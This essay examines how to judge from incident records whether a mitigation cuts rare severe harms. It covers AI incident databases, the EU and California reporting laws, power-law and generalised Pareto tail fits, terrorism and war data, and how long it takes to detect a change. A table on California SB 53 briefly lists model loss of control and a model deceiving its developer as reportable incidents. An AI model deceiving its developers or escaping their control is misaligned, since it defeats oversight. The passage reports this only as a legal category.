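OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts hazards, which concern harm that could plausibly happen, as well as incidents. Its hazards from September 2026 include a warning by China's minister of state security and a television interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic. The monitor's much larger total, about 18,100 in early October 2026 according to OECD figures, therefore doesn't mean that it has found ten times as much harm.

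The monitor also counts some incidents more than once. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it gathers articles for four days after an event, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Severe incidents stay in the news longest, so the duplicates are probably concentrated in the severe tail of the distribution.

In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which used a broader definition and a four-step severity scale. That method assigned the level of harm with 76% precision and 76% recall. The OECD has been reclassifying the older entries, but until it finishes, a change in the series around November 2024 may come from the new software.

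The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* is more useful for studying severity, but it is not independent evidence because it adds scores to incidents from the AI Incident Database. It rates each type of harm as negligible, minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic, and "negligible" includes no reported harm. MIT FutureTech used a closely related scale in a survey of experts, with numerical limits for some harms.

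| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

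On this scale, the Taipei scam could be counted as either one level 3 incident or 20,000 level 1 incidents. A mitigation that cut a death toll from 100 to 99 would lower the level, but one that cut it from 90 to 1 would not. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Evidence on the tracker's accuracy is thin. Spot checks in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which introduced the scoring tool, suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Several models agreed with the reviewers' joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is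 perfect, so matching it is weak evidence of accuracy.

Even a small error rate can distort the count of a rare category. In the example with 388 minor incidents and 12 severe ones, rating 3% of the minor incidents as severe would add about 12 false severe incidents and double the severe count. A person should therefore read every incident near the cut-off, however the model rated it.

### Keeping old and new incidents comparable

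Counting severe incidents instead of taking their share of the total removes the error in the reporting example, because the count stays at 12. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* relies on shares when it reports that harm in its toxic and malicious content category has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. The drop in those ratings could equally mean that people have stopped submitting trivial cases.

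Analysts should also date incidents by when they happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. They include a wrongful arrest from 2021, an earthquake-warning failure from 2023, and a cluster of incidents from Kosovo. The cluster is there partly because Atherton, an editor of the database, searched the country's local news for older cases. Dating these incidents by when they were added would make them look like a sudden rise in the summer of 2026.

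Dating incidents by when they happened, however, makes the latest months look safer than they were, because some recent incidents have not reached the database yet. When a mitigation is new, those are the months used to judge it. One solution is to give every incident the same time to appear, for example by counting only incidents that entered the database within a year of happening and leaving out the most recent year. Saving a copy of the data also helps, because Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's counts for past years keep changing.

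The same people or the same model should score old and new incidents together, in random order and with the dates removed. Otherwise, scorers who know about the mitigation may be more lenient with later cases. A language model may recognise a famous incident even without its date, so removing dates does not guarantee blind scoring. The MIT team plans to reclassify its whole database with a new model and new instructions. This is better than using the new model only for new incidents, but the new scores should not be combined with the old ones in a single series.

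Analysts should list the dates on which reporting rules, definitions or software changed and check for jumps in the incident record on those dates. If incidents that the mitigation could not have affected also jump on the same date, the change in reporting is the likely cause.

### What the law makes companies report

New legal duties could create large jumps in recorded incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 73 covers "serious incidents", with California's SB 53, which covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced AI models.

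| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model |
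| Must harm have occurred? | Yes | Not for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's incident-reporting duties have applied since January 2026. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. An amendment postponed the EU's duties to December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), so few Article 73 reports are likely before those dates. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate EU duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

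These laws weaken the case for counting severe incidents. Counting them works when reporting of minor incidents changes, but Article 73 applies to serious incidents, so their recorded number may rise from late 2027 even if AI becomes safer. California's deception clause would lower the share of incidents that are severe by adding events that may have harmed nobody.

The reporting deadlines can come too early to establish an incident's final severity. Nobody knows the final cost of an infrastructure failure after two days, and injured people may die after the first report. Analysts should measure severity at a fixed interval after every incident, such as one year. They should also record how each incident came to light, and repeat the comparison without the incidents that only a legal report revealed. Both laws require reports to public authorities, so databases built from news will include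 only the cases that become public.

### Why five levels cannot show a power law

Fitting a power law requires knowing how many times worse one level is than the next, which ordinal ratings don't show. Suppose 40 incidents reach level 3 and 10 of them reach level 4. If the level numbers measured harm directly, level 4 would be a third worse than level 3, and the tail index would be about 4.8. If each level meant ten times the harm of the one below, the index would be 0.6, and the average harm under the power law would be infinite. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which index is right.

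Giving severity bands numerical limits helps only a little. An analyst who assumes a power law can estimate its index from the number of incidents in each band of financial loss. But each of the middle bands covers a hundredfold range, so nearly all the incidents in the tail will fall into one or two bands, which is too few to check whether a lognormal would fit equally well.

The simplest alternative is to count incidents at or above a chosen level and compare the rates. Another is ordinal regression, which uses the order of the levels without assuming distances between them. A common version is

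$$\ln\frac{P(\text{level}\ge j)}{P(\text{level}<j)}=c_j+b\,T,$$

where $T$ is 0 before the mitigation and 1 after it. Each level has its own constant $c_j$, and the mitigation multiplies the odds of reaching any level by $e^b$. An analyst who expects a mitigation to stop escalation should also try a separate $b$ for each level.

Ordinal regression describes shares, so changes in reporting can distort its results. In the reporting example, the odds that an incident was severe were 12 to 388 before the change and 12 to 776 after it. The regression would estimate $e^b=0.5$, making it look as if a useless mitigation had halved the odds. It is safer to use only severity levels at which the record is nearly complete, and to report the counts alongside the estimate.

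Scales also have a maximum level. The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, and both Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 for the scale to be consistent with its financial damage. A reform that cut the financial damage of such an accident tenfold would probably leave it at level 7, so the record would show no improvement. Many events also have no INES score, including 102 of the 174 in Wheatley and colleagues' dataset. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is responsible for the scale, both promotes and regulates nuclear energy and, as of 2015, did not publish a historical database of scores.

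### Near misses and Heinrich's triangle

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a driverless car running a red light at an empty junction. Near misses are much more common than severe incidents, so a change in their rate shows up sooner.

The idea that small events predict large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety trainers draw this ratio as a triangle, and many have concluded that preventing minor accidents will prevent major ones in proportion. The safety engineer Fred Manuele objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that the original records are missing, so nobody can check the ratio, and that fewer minor accidents do not necessarily mean fewer severe ones.

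Heinrich's estimate was for similar accidents, and a roughly stable ratio among those is plausible while conditions stay the same. But a mitigation changes the conditions. If the ratio is fixed, the share of incidents that are severe never changes. An analyst who assumes a fixed ratio when judging a mitigation therefore rules out in advance that it stops incidents from escalating or works only on minor ones.

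Near misses are good evidence when they share a cause with the severe incidents and reporting is steady. Most of the OECD's hazards, such as a minister's warning about AI, fail the first condition because they aren't accidents that nearly happened. Steady reporting is hard to achieve because near misses leave no victims and somebody has to choose to report them. Wei and Heim point out that the prospect of fines deters voluntary reports. A company that stops punishing staff for mistakes may therefore record more near misses while becoming safer. Events that machines log automatically, such as emergency braking, avoid this problem as long as the logging rules don't change.

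## Fitting the tail with few extreme events

Once incident records are comparable over time, an analyst can count the severe incidents before and after a mitigation. Counting doesn't work for the very largest incidents, because each period may contain only one or none. To estimate how often those occur, the analyst has to fit a curve to the less extreme incidents and extend it. This requires measuring severity in units such as deaths or dollars, rather than ordinal levels. The estimate is usually much less certain than it looks when reported as a single number.

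### A five-step procedure

Clauset and colleagues set out a popular procedure for fitting power laws, which begins by choosing the threshold $u$. For each candidate threshold, the analyst fits a power law to the incidents above it and finds the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative shares, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The analyst then chooses the threshold with the smallest distance. The fit is poor if the threshold is so low that it includes incidents that don't follow the power law, or so high that the few remaining incidents differ from it by chance.

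The second step is to estimate the tail index from the $n$ incidents above the threshold, using the Hill estimator:

$$\hat a=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(x_i/u)},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\hat a}{\sqrt n}.$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail index $a$ is the value that would have made the observed severities most probable. Under a power law, the logarithm of $x/u$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/a$, so the estimate is one divided by the average logarithm. For the incidents of 12, 15, 20, 40 and 400 deaths in the previous section, with a threshold of $u=10$, the logarithms add up to 6.36. The estimate is $5/6.36=0.79$, with a standard error of about 0.35.

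The formula gives an answer even if the data look nothing like a power law, so the third step is to test the fit. The analyst simulates a few thousand records that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. The analyst then repeats the first two steps, including the choice of threshold, on each simulated record. The P-value is the share of simulated records that fit their own power law worse than the real record fits its own. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this share is 0.1 or less.

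A power law that passes may still be no better than another curve. The fourth step compares it with alternatives such as the lognormal by adding up, over all the incidents in the tail, how much more probable one curve makes each severity than the other:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_{\text{power law}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{lognormal}}(x_i)}.$$

A positive $R$ favours the power law and a negative $R$ favours the lognormal, but only if the magnitude of $R$ is large compared with its expected random variation.

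Last, the analyst measures the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. The analyst draws a new record of the same length at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and estimates both the threshold and the index again. After about a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much both estimates could have varied by chance. The two are estimated together because an interval for the index at one fixed threshold leaves out the uncertainty about where the tail begins.

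Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. The fit test ruled out a power law for seven of them. Among the rest, only word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* had no plausible alternative to a power law. Deaths in wars and in terrorist attacks were consistent with a power law, but also with a lognormal.

The procedure needs a lot of data. In a deliberately difficult test, it needed about 1,000 tail observations to locate the threshold well. An analyst with 20 severe incidents should usually fix the threshold on other grounds, such as the level above which the record is complete, and then show the results for several other thresholds.

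### What 20 events can show

Suppose 20 events exceed the threshold and the estimated index is 1.5. The standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{20}\approx0.34$, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.2.

| Tail index | Chance that a tail event exceeds 10 times the threshold | Chance that it exceeds 100 times the threshold | Average severity of tail events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (lower end) | 14% | 1 in 48 | Infinite |
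| 1.5 (estimate) | 3.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 times the threshold |
| 2.16 (upper end) | 0.7% | 1 in 21,000 | 1.9 times the threshold |

The chance of an event 100 times the threshold differs about 430-fold between the two ends. The uncertainty is much smaller close to the threshold, where the data are.

Even this interval is a little too narrow, because it assumes that the power law is correct and the threshold is known. With only 20 events, the exact standard error is also slightly larger, at 0.37, and estimates are about 5% too high on average.

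In the first section, a mitigation that raised the index from 1.5 to 2 made thousand-death incidents ten times rarer. Both values lie well inside this interval, so 20 events could not show whether such a mitigation had worked. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 225 events.

### When to use the generalised Pareto

The generalised Pareto distribution has a shape $\gamma$ and a scale $s$, and the analyst estimates both from the amounts by which incidents exceed the threshold $u$. It becomes a pure power law when $s=\gamma u$. The Hill estimator always gives a heavy tail, but the generalised Pareto can also fit an exponential tail or one with a maximum severity.

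This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives large-sample standard errors for the shape $\gamma$ of $(1+\gamma)/\sqrt n$ for the generalised Pareto and $\gamma/\sqrt n$ for the Hill estimator. If the tail index is 1.5, the shape is 0.67, and the generalised Pareto's 95% interval for the shape with 20 events would run from about −0.06 to 1.4. That range includes both tails with a maximum and tails with an infinite mean. Fitting the generalised Pareto would take about 125 events to match the Hill estimator's precision with 20.

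But the Hill estimator can give a precise estimate that is wrong. Belzile and Davison compared it with the generalised Pareto distribution on summer rainfall in Padua between 1878 and 2016. The Hill estimator gave much heavier tails, and its forecast of the wettest day in 100 years kept rising as they lowered the threshold, while the generalised Pareto forecast hardly changed.

The generalised Pareto is therefore better when there are a hundred or more tail events, or when the tail may be thin or have a maximum, for example because damage is capped. A pure power law is more useful with a few dozen events, but only if there is an independent reason to expect a power law, such as a known process of escalation or a good fit in a much larger record of similar incidents. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 events for any fit.

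### How surprising were the September 11 attacks?

Clauset and Woodard show how to report this kind of uncertainty well. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the 2001 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, and estimated how likely at least one attack of that size was, given the rest of the record. The next largest attack, in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500.

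A simple version of the calculation uses a threshold of 10 deaths, the 994 attacks that reached it, and a tail index of 1.4. The chance that any given one of those attacks kills at least 2,749 people is $(2749/10)^{-1.4}$, or about 1 in 2,600. The expected number of such attacks is therefore $994/2600\approx0.38$, and the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-0.38}\approx32\%$.

Clauset and Woodard then repeated the estimate on 10,000 bootstrap records for each of several tail models, including the stretched exponential, which falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential.

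| Tail model | Chance of at least one such event, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |

Clauset and Woodard summarised the result as 11% to 35%, but that range covers only the central estimates, and the intervals run from 6% to 67%. Re-estimating the threshold for each bootstrap record more than doubled the width of the power law's interval, because 15% of the records gave a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths and a much heavier tail. They chose not to average the models, since an average can hide how much their estimates differ. They also repeated the power-law analysis on a second database and got 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. They concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier.

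Reich and Porter (2013) replied in the same journal with *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the same data and found that the answer depended heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold (deaths) | Events above it | Shape $\gamma$ (90% interval) | Chance of a September 11-sized event |
|---|---|---|---|
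| 10 | 853 | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 8.9% |
| 50 | 102 | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.50) | 1% |
| 100 | 33 | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.25) | Nearly 0 |

Reich and Porter prefer the higher thresholds, partly because they doubt that 853 attacks were comparable to September 11. Mohler (2013), in a reply with the same title, explained why the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance may choose too low a threshold. If both the data and the model put 4% of tail events above some size, the gap between them beyond that point can't exceed four percentage points, however badly the model fits there. The method can therefore choose a curve that fits mid-sized attacks well but the largest ones badly. For attacks with explosives, Mohler fitted a separate power law to the 43 events above 80 deaths, and the estimated chance fell from 37% to about 4%. But Mohler chose the 80-death threshold by looking at the data, and acknowledged that 40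 to 50 events may be too few.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard answered that flexible curves are more likely to overfit as the threshold rises and the sample shrinks. They also argued for giving some priority to the power law, because researchers had proposed mechanisms that would produce one in terrorism.

The data can't settle which estimate is better. The curve through all 994 attacks uses small attacks to predict enormous ones, and the near-zero estimate uses 33 attacks to rule out one five times larger than any of them. A few decades without another such attack would therefore be weak evidence that a mitigation worked, since estimates of the chance of one during the original 40-year record range from nearly zero to 67%. The estimates also reflect the counterterrorism already in place because, as Clauset and Woodard note, the record contains only the attacks that earlier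 prevention failed to stop.

The bootstrap intervals may be too narrow as well. In another of the replies, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) applied Clauset and Woodard's method in six ways to simulated data with a known true probability. The 90% intervals contained that probability about 90% of the time in four cases, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One failure came from treating the threshold as known, and the other from data that followed a generalised Pareto, for which the method tended to give low thresholds and heavy tails. A bootstrap is poor at revealing the second kind of error. According to *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011), the standard version does not properly capture the Hill estimator's bias.

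### Mistakes that make a fit look better than it is

The earlier warning about choosing thresholds after seeing the results also applies to fitted tails. Fitting the tail at a series of thresholds, as in the previous section, can reveal that an estimate depends on the threshold, but Belzile and Davison warn that plots of the results are often very rough. Neighbouring estimates also share most of their data, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. As a safeguard for outlier tests on samples of 10 to 100, Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, suggest requiring significant results at consecutive thresholds numbering about one-tenth of the sample size.

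A before-and-after comparison also needs the same threshold in both periods. Otherwise the two indices describe different parts of the distribution and can differ even when the distribution hasn't changed.

Many older studies fitted a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, because a power law is straight on such a plot. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 simulated values with a true index of 1.5. The line gave an index of about 0.4, with a stated standard error of only 0.05, so a tail with a finite mean appeared to have an infinite one. The Hill estimator gave 1.50. A close fit doesn't establish that the data follow a power law, since samples of 100 values from a lognormal and an exponential distribution also looked roughly straight.

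Goodness-of-fit tests rarely reject any model when the sample is small. With 100 or fewer observations, Clauset and colleagues' test typically accepted the power law even when the data came from a lognormal or exponential distribution. A report that 20 incidents "are consistent with a power law" therefore provides almost no information about the shape of the tail. The useful check is to fit a lognormal as well and see whether the conclusion about the mitigation changes.

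Rounded severities show up as spikes at numbers such as 10, 20, 100 and 200. Clauset and Woodard found such spikes in their second database and thought they might explain why the power law failed the fit test there. Whole-number severities also cause a problem because the Hill formula assumes a continuous scale. Replacing $u$ with $u-\tfrac12$ in the formula largely corrects this when the threshold $u$ is about 6 or more.

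Imputed severities, filled in where the real ones are missing, can be worse. Suppose an editor adds five events that killed "at least 10" people to the 20 events with an index of 1.5, and enters each as exactly 10, the threshold. Each adds one to the count and nothing to the sum of logarithms, so the estimate rises to about 1.9. If such entries are more common after a mitigation, perhaps because recent investigations are unfinished, the tail will seem to have thinned. It is better to draw the uncertain severities at random from a plausible range, refit many times, and report the spread.

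The standard error also assumes that events are independent. Mohler notes that terrorist attacks cluster over weeks and months, and Schoenberg (2013), in another reply to Clauset and Woodard, compares them to earthquakes and their aftershocks. If 20 events are ten pairs with nearly equal severities, they carry about as much information as ten events, and the standard error is 0.47 instead of 0.34. Analysts can find clusters by plotting the dates, then either keep only the largest event in each cluster or bootstrap whole clusters instead of single events.

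Finally, a single event can strongly affect the estimate. Without the 400-death incident, the index for the five incidents above rises from 0.79 to 1.50. Even with 20 events and an index of 1.5, one more event at 100 times the threshold would lower the estimate to 1.17. Analysts can check for this by leaving out each of the largest events in turn and refitting. This check doesn't justify permanently deleting the largest event. Clauset and Woodard removed September 11 to test whether it was surprising given the other attacks, but removing the worst disaster from only one side of a before-and-after comparison would bias the result.

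### When the mean appears to be infinite

Decisions about mitigations often depend on the average harm per incident. The sample mean tends to understate this average when harm is heavy-tailed. A fitted curve can account for very large incidents missing from the record, but if its tail index is 1 or less, its mean is infinite, which is impossible for deaths because the population is finite.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), who also dispute that war has declined, proposed a way round this problem in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths, and scaled the death tolls to today's population. A generalised Pareto distribution fitted to conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths had a shape parameter of about 1.59, equivalent to a tail index of 0.63, so the mean appeared to be infinite.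 They took the world's population, $H=7.2$ billion, as the maximum possible death toll.

Their method stretches the severity scale so that the maximum moves to infinity. With $L$ as the minimum severity, a conflict with $y$ deaths gets the value

$$z=L-H\ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right).$$

The transformation hardly changes small and medium values. A war with 10 million deaths gets a value of about 10.01 million. One that killed half of humanity, 3.6 billion people, would get about 5 billion, and $z$ grows without limit as $y$ approaches the whole population. Cirillo and Taleb can therefore fit an ordinary heavy tail to $z$. They then convert the fitted curve back to deaths, where it stops at $H$ and so must have a finite mean.

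Taleb and Cirillo call the result the *shadow mean*. For conflicts above 145,000 scaled deaths, it was about 37 million, compared with a sample mean of about 18 million. Across the thresholds they tried, the shadow mean was 1.9 to 2.9 times the sample mean. Cutting off a power law at $H$ would also give a finite mean. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015), they say the advantage of their transformation is that it is smooth, which lets them use the standard theory of extremes. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemic deaths.

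The shadow mean is much more sensitive to the shape than to the maximum, $H$. Raising $H$ to 9 billion increased the shadow mean by only about 9%. Moving the shape two standard errors either way, with the scale held fixed, gives shadow means from about 15 million to 55 million, a range that includes the sample mean. The direction of the correction is therefore more certain than its size.

The historical data are also poor. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb redrew each death toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates and found that the shape hardly changed. They also removed up to 10% of the tail events at random, repeating this 100,000 times, and the apparent mean was still infinite in more than 99% of cases. These checks cover errors in individual death tolls and missing conflicts, but not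 the choice of a generalised Pareto distribution or of the threshold, which put 59% of all the conflicts in the "tail" in the unscaled data.

The bounded mean is most useful for judging a mitigation when harm has a firm physical or financial limit, such as a city's population or the total funds in a payment system. If the mitigation lowers that limit, the analyst should use a different $H$ before and after. Expected harm can then fall a great deal even if the recorded incidents look the same in both periods.

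## Testing for a change and working out how long to wait

After assembling a comparable record and fitting the tail, the analyst tests whether the distribution changed after the mitigation. Incidents above the threshold may have become less frequent, or the tail may have become thinner, which means a higher tail index. These changes need separate tests because either can happen without the other. For example, halving the incident rate doesn't change the tail index, so a test of the index alone would miss it.

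Both tests need a lot of data. Before the mitigation starts, an analyst can work out how long it will take to collect enough, which is often decades or centuries.

### Comparing two tail indices

The Hill estimate is one divided by an average logarithm, so comparing two tail indices means comparing two averages. With $n$ tail events, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt n$ times the index. Because this proportion is the same for any index, it is convenient to work with the logarithm of the ratio $r$ between the two indices. The standard error of $\ln r$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$ when each period has $n$ tail events.

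A test at the 5% level reports a change when the estimate of $\ln r$ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a change that really happened. For 80% power, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. Therefore

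$$|\ln r|=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{2\times2.80^2}{(\ln r)^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

| Change in the tail index | Tail events needed in each period | Needed afterwards if the earlier record is very long |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 13 | 7 |
| Doubles | 33 | 16 |
| Rises by 50% | 95 | 48 |
| Rises by a third (1.5 to 2) | 190 | 95 |
| Rises by 10% | 1,730 | 860 |

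The last column comes from replacing $2/n$ with $1/n_1+1/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of tail events before and after the intervention. Even an infinitely long earlier record only halves the number of later events the analyst needs.

In the nuclear accident model described earlier, better operator training roughly doubled the index, from 0.54 to 1.11. Detecting a change that large would take about 30 accidents above the threshold before the training and another 30 after it. With one severe incident a year, detecting a rise in the index from 1.5 to 2 would take 190 years of records before the mitigation and another 190 years after it.

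These figures are also optimistic because they assume that events are independent, that both tails follow a power law, and that the analyst chose the date of the change in advance.

### When a lull becomes surprising

Counting events above a threshold is simpler. Suppose they arrive independently at a constant rate, averaging $\lambda$ events over some period. The chance of seeing none in that period is $e^{-\lambda}$, which drops below 5% when $\lambda$ exceeds $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. A period with no events is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level only if the old rate would have produced about three or more on average.

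If disasters used to happen once every ten years on average, the public has to wait 30 years without one before concluding that the rate has fallen. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be a 14% chance of going 20 years without a disaster.

The test can succeed after 30 years at the earliest, but it may well take longer. If the mitigation halved the rate of disasters, the chance of seeing none in those 30 years is only 22%. Even if it prevented 90% of disasters, the chance is 74%.

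To have a good chance of detecting a halved rate, the analyst needs a period in which the old rate would have produced about 20 events. Seeing 12 or fewer would then suggest that the rate had fallen, because the old rate would produce so few only 4% of the time. If the rate had halved, the analyst would have a 79% chance of seeing 12 or fewer.

| Rate before the mitigation | Years without an event before the lull is surprising | Years for about an 80% chance of detecting a halved rate |
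|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 3 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 years | 30 | 200 |
| 1 in 50 years | 150 | 1,000 |

The table treats the old rate as known, but analysts usually estimate it from a handful of events. A small adjustment allows for this. If the rate never changed, each event was equally likely to fall in any year of the record. The chance that all $k$ events fell in the first $T_1$ years and none in the following $T_2$ is

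$$\left(\frac{T_1}{T_1+T_2}\right)^k.$$

If there were three disasters in the 30 years before a mitigation, it takes 51 years without a disaster for this chance to fall below 5%. If there were ten in the 100 years before, it takes 35 years.

Clustering also lengthens the wait. If disasters tend to come in pairs, a period that would have produced three disasters on average would have produced only 1.5 pairs on average, so the chance of seeing none is 22% instead of 5%.

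Lowering the threshold shortens the wait. With an index of 1.5, events above one-tenth of the original threshold are about 32 times as common, so a 30-year wait becomes roughly one year. But the result then mostly describes smaller events, and it is evidence about the largest ones only if there is good reason to think the mitigation affects both.

### The long peace

The best-studied dispute of this kind is about war. No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the two world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly on a large scale. The historian John Gaddis called this the "long peace" in 1986. People have credited nuclear weapons, the United Nations, trade, alliances and the spread of democracy, but none of these can deserve credit unless large wars have actually become less likely.

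Clauset examined 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, using the Correlates of War database, which includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

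He then simulated histories in which nothing had changed. The method works for any incident record that has dates and severities:

1. Keep the recorded start date of every war.
2. Give each war a new severity, drawn at random from the 95 recorded severities, allowing repeats.
3. Check whether the simulated history contains a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and calculate the share of histories that contain one.

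Drawing the severities at random removes any link between when a war started and how many people it killed. The simulated histories therefore show how much the record would vary by chance if the severity distribution had never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a lull at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1939. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

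Because the simulation keeps the real dates, it tests for a change in severity but not in how often wars start. Clauset tested the timing separately and found that the gaps between wars were consistent with a constant rate.

The 62% figure is the chance that such a lull appears *somewhere* in the record, which is much higher than the chance that it appears in one particular period. If large wars were equally likely in every year, each of the 24 would have had a 64 in 181 chance of starting after 1939, and the chance of five or fewer starting then would be about 10%. If we treat the earlier rate of 19 wars in 117 years as exactly known, that chance falls to about 5%.

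The right figure depends on how people chose the date. It is 10% if they named 1940 in advance and 62% if they searched the whole record for its quietest stretch. Historians chose the end of the Second World War because it was important, but it was important partly because so many people had just died, so a fair figure is probably somewhere in between. Even 10% would not justify confidence that large wars had become less likely.

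### How much longer the peace would have to last

Clauset also extended the simulation into the future. In each simulated year, a new war started with a fixed probability, set to match the historical average of one war every 1.91 years, and received a random severity. He compared these histories with a continuation of the postwar trend of one large war every 12.8 years. The trend became statistically significant when 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than the trend did.

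This took about 100 years from 2003. In the Nautilus interview *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model with information about who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, the date would come only a few decades earlier.

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, objected that this makes the evidence sound as if it will arrive all at once. If 100 more peaceful years would be enough to reject an unchanging process, then 50 would already be substantial evidence against it. They also pointed out that other hypotheses fit the record just as well, such as the hypothesis that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became nearly impossible after 1945. No war since then has come near that size, so the data can't reject this hypothesis either, and there is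 no statistical reason to treat "nothing changed" as the default.

I think of this as the most useful objection in the dispute, because it applies to every mitigation aimed at rare disasters.

 

### Dividing deaths by world population

Spagat and van Weezel got a different result by measuring severity as battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. They also used a larger database, compiled by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, which includes civil wars. It has 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945 and 212 that began between 1946 and 2007.

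Their test is easy to reproduce. The Second World War killed 781 people per 100,000, and was the only one of the 362 earlier wars to reach that level. If each of the 212 later wars also had a 1 in 362 chance of reaching it, the chance that none did would be $(361/362)^{212}$, or 56%. They repeated the calculation at every lower severity.

| Severity (deaths per 100,000) | Wars that large up to 1945 | Wars that large after 1945 | Chance of so few if nothing changed |
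|---|---|---|---|
| 781 (Second World War) | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| 499 (First World War) | 2 | 0 | 31% |
| 52 (American Civil War) | 3 | 0 | 17% |
| 51 (Chinese Civil War, second phase) | 3 | 1 | 47% |

The chance did not fall below 5% at any severity when the record was split at 1945, but with the split at 1950 it fell below 5% over a wide range of severities, and in places below 1%. The difference comes largely from two wars, in China and Korea, which started between those dates and so moved from the "after" period to the "before" period. A conclusion that depends so heavily on moving the split by five years is fragile, particularly as Spagat and van Weezel had tried both dates.

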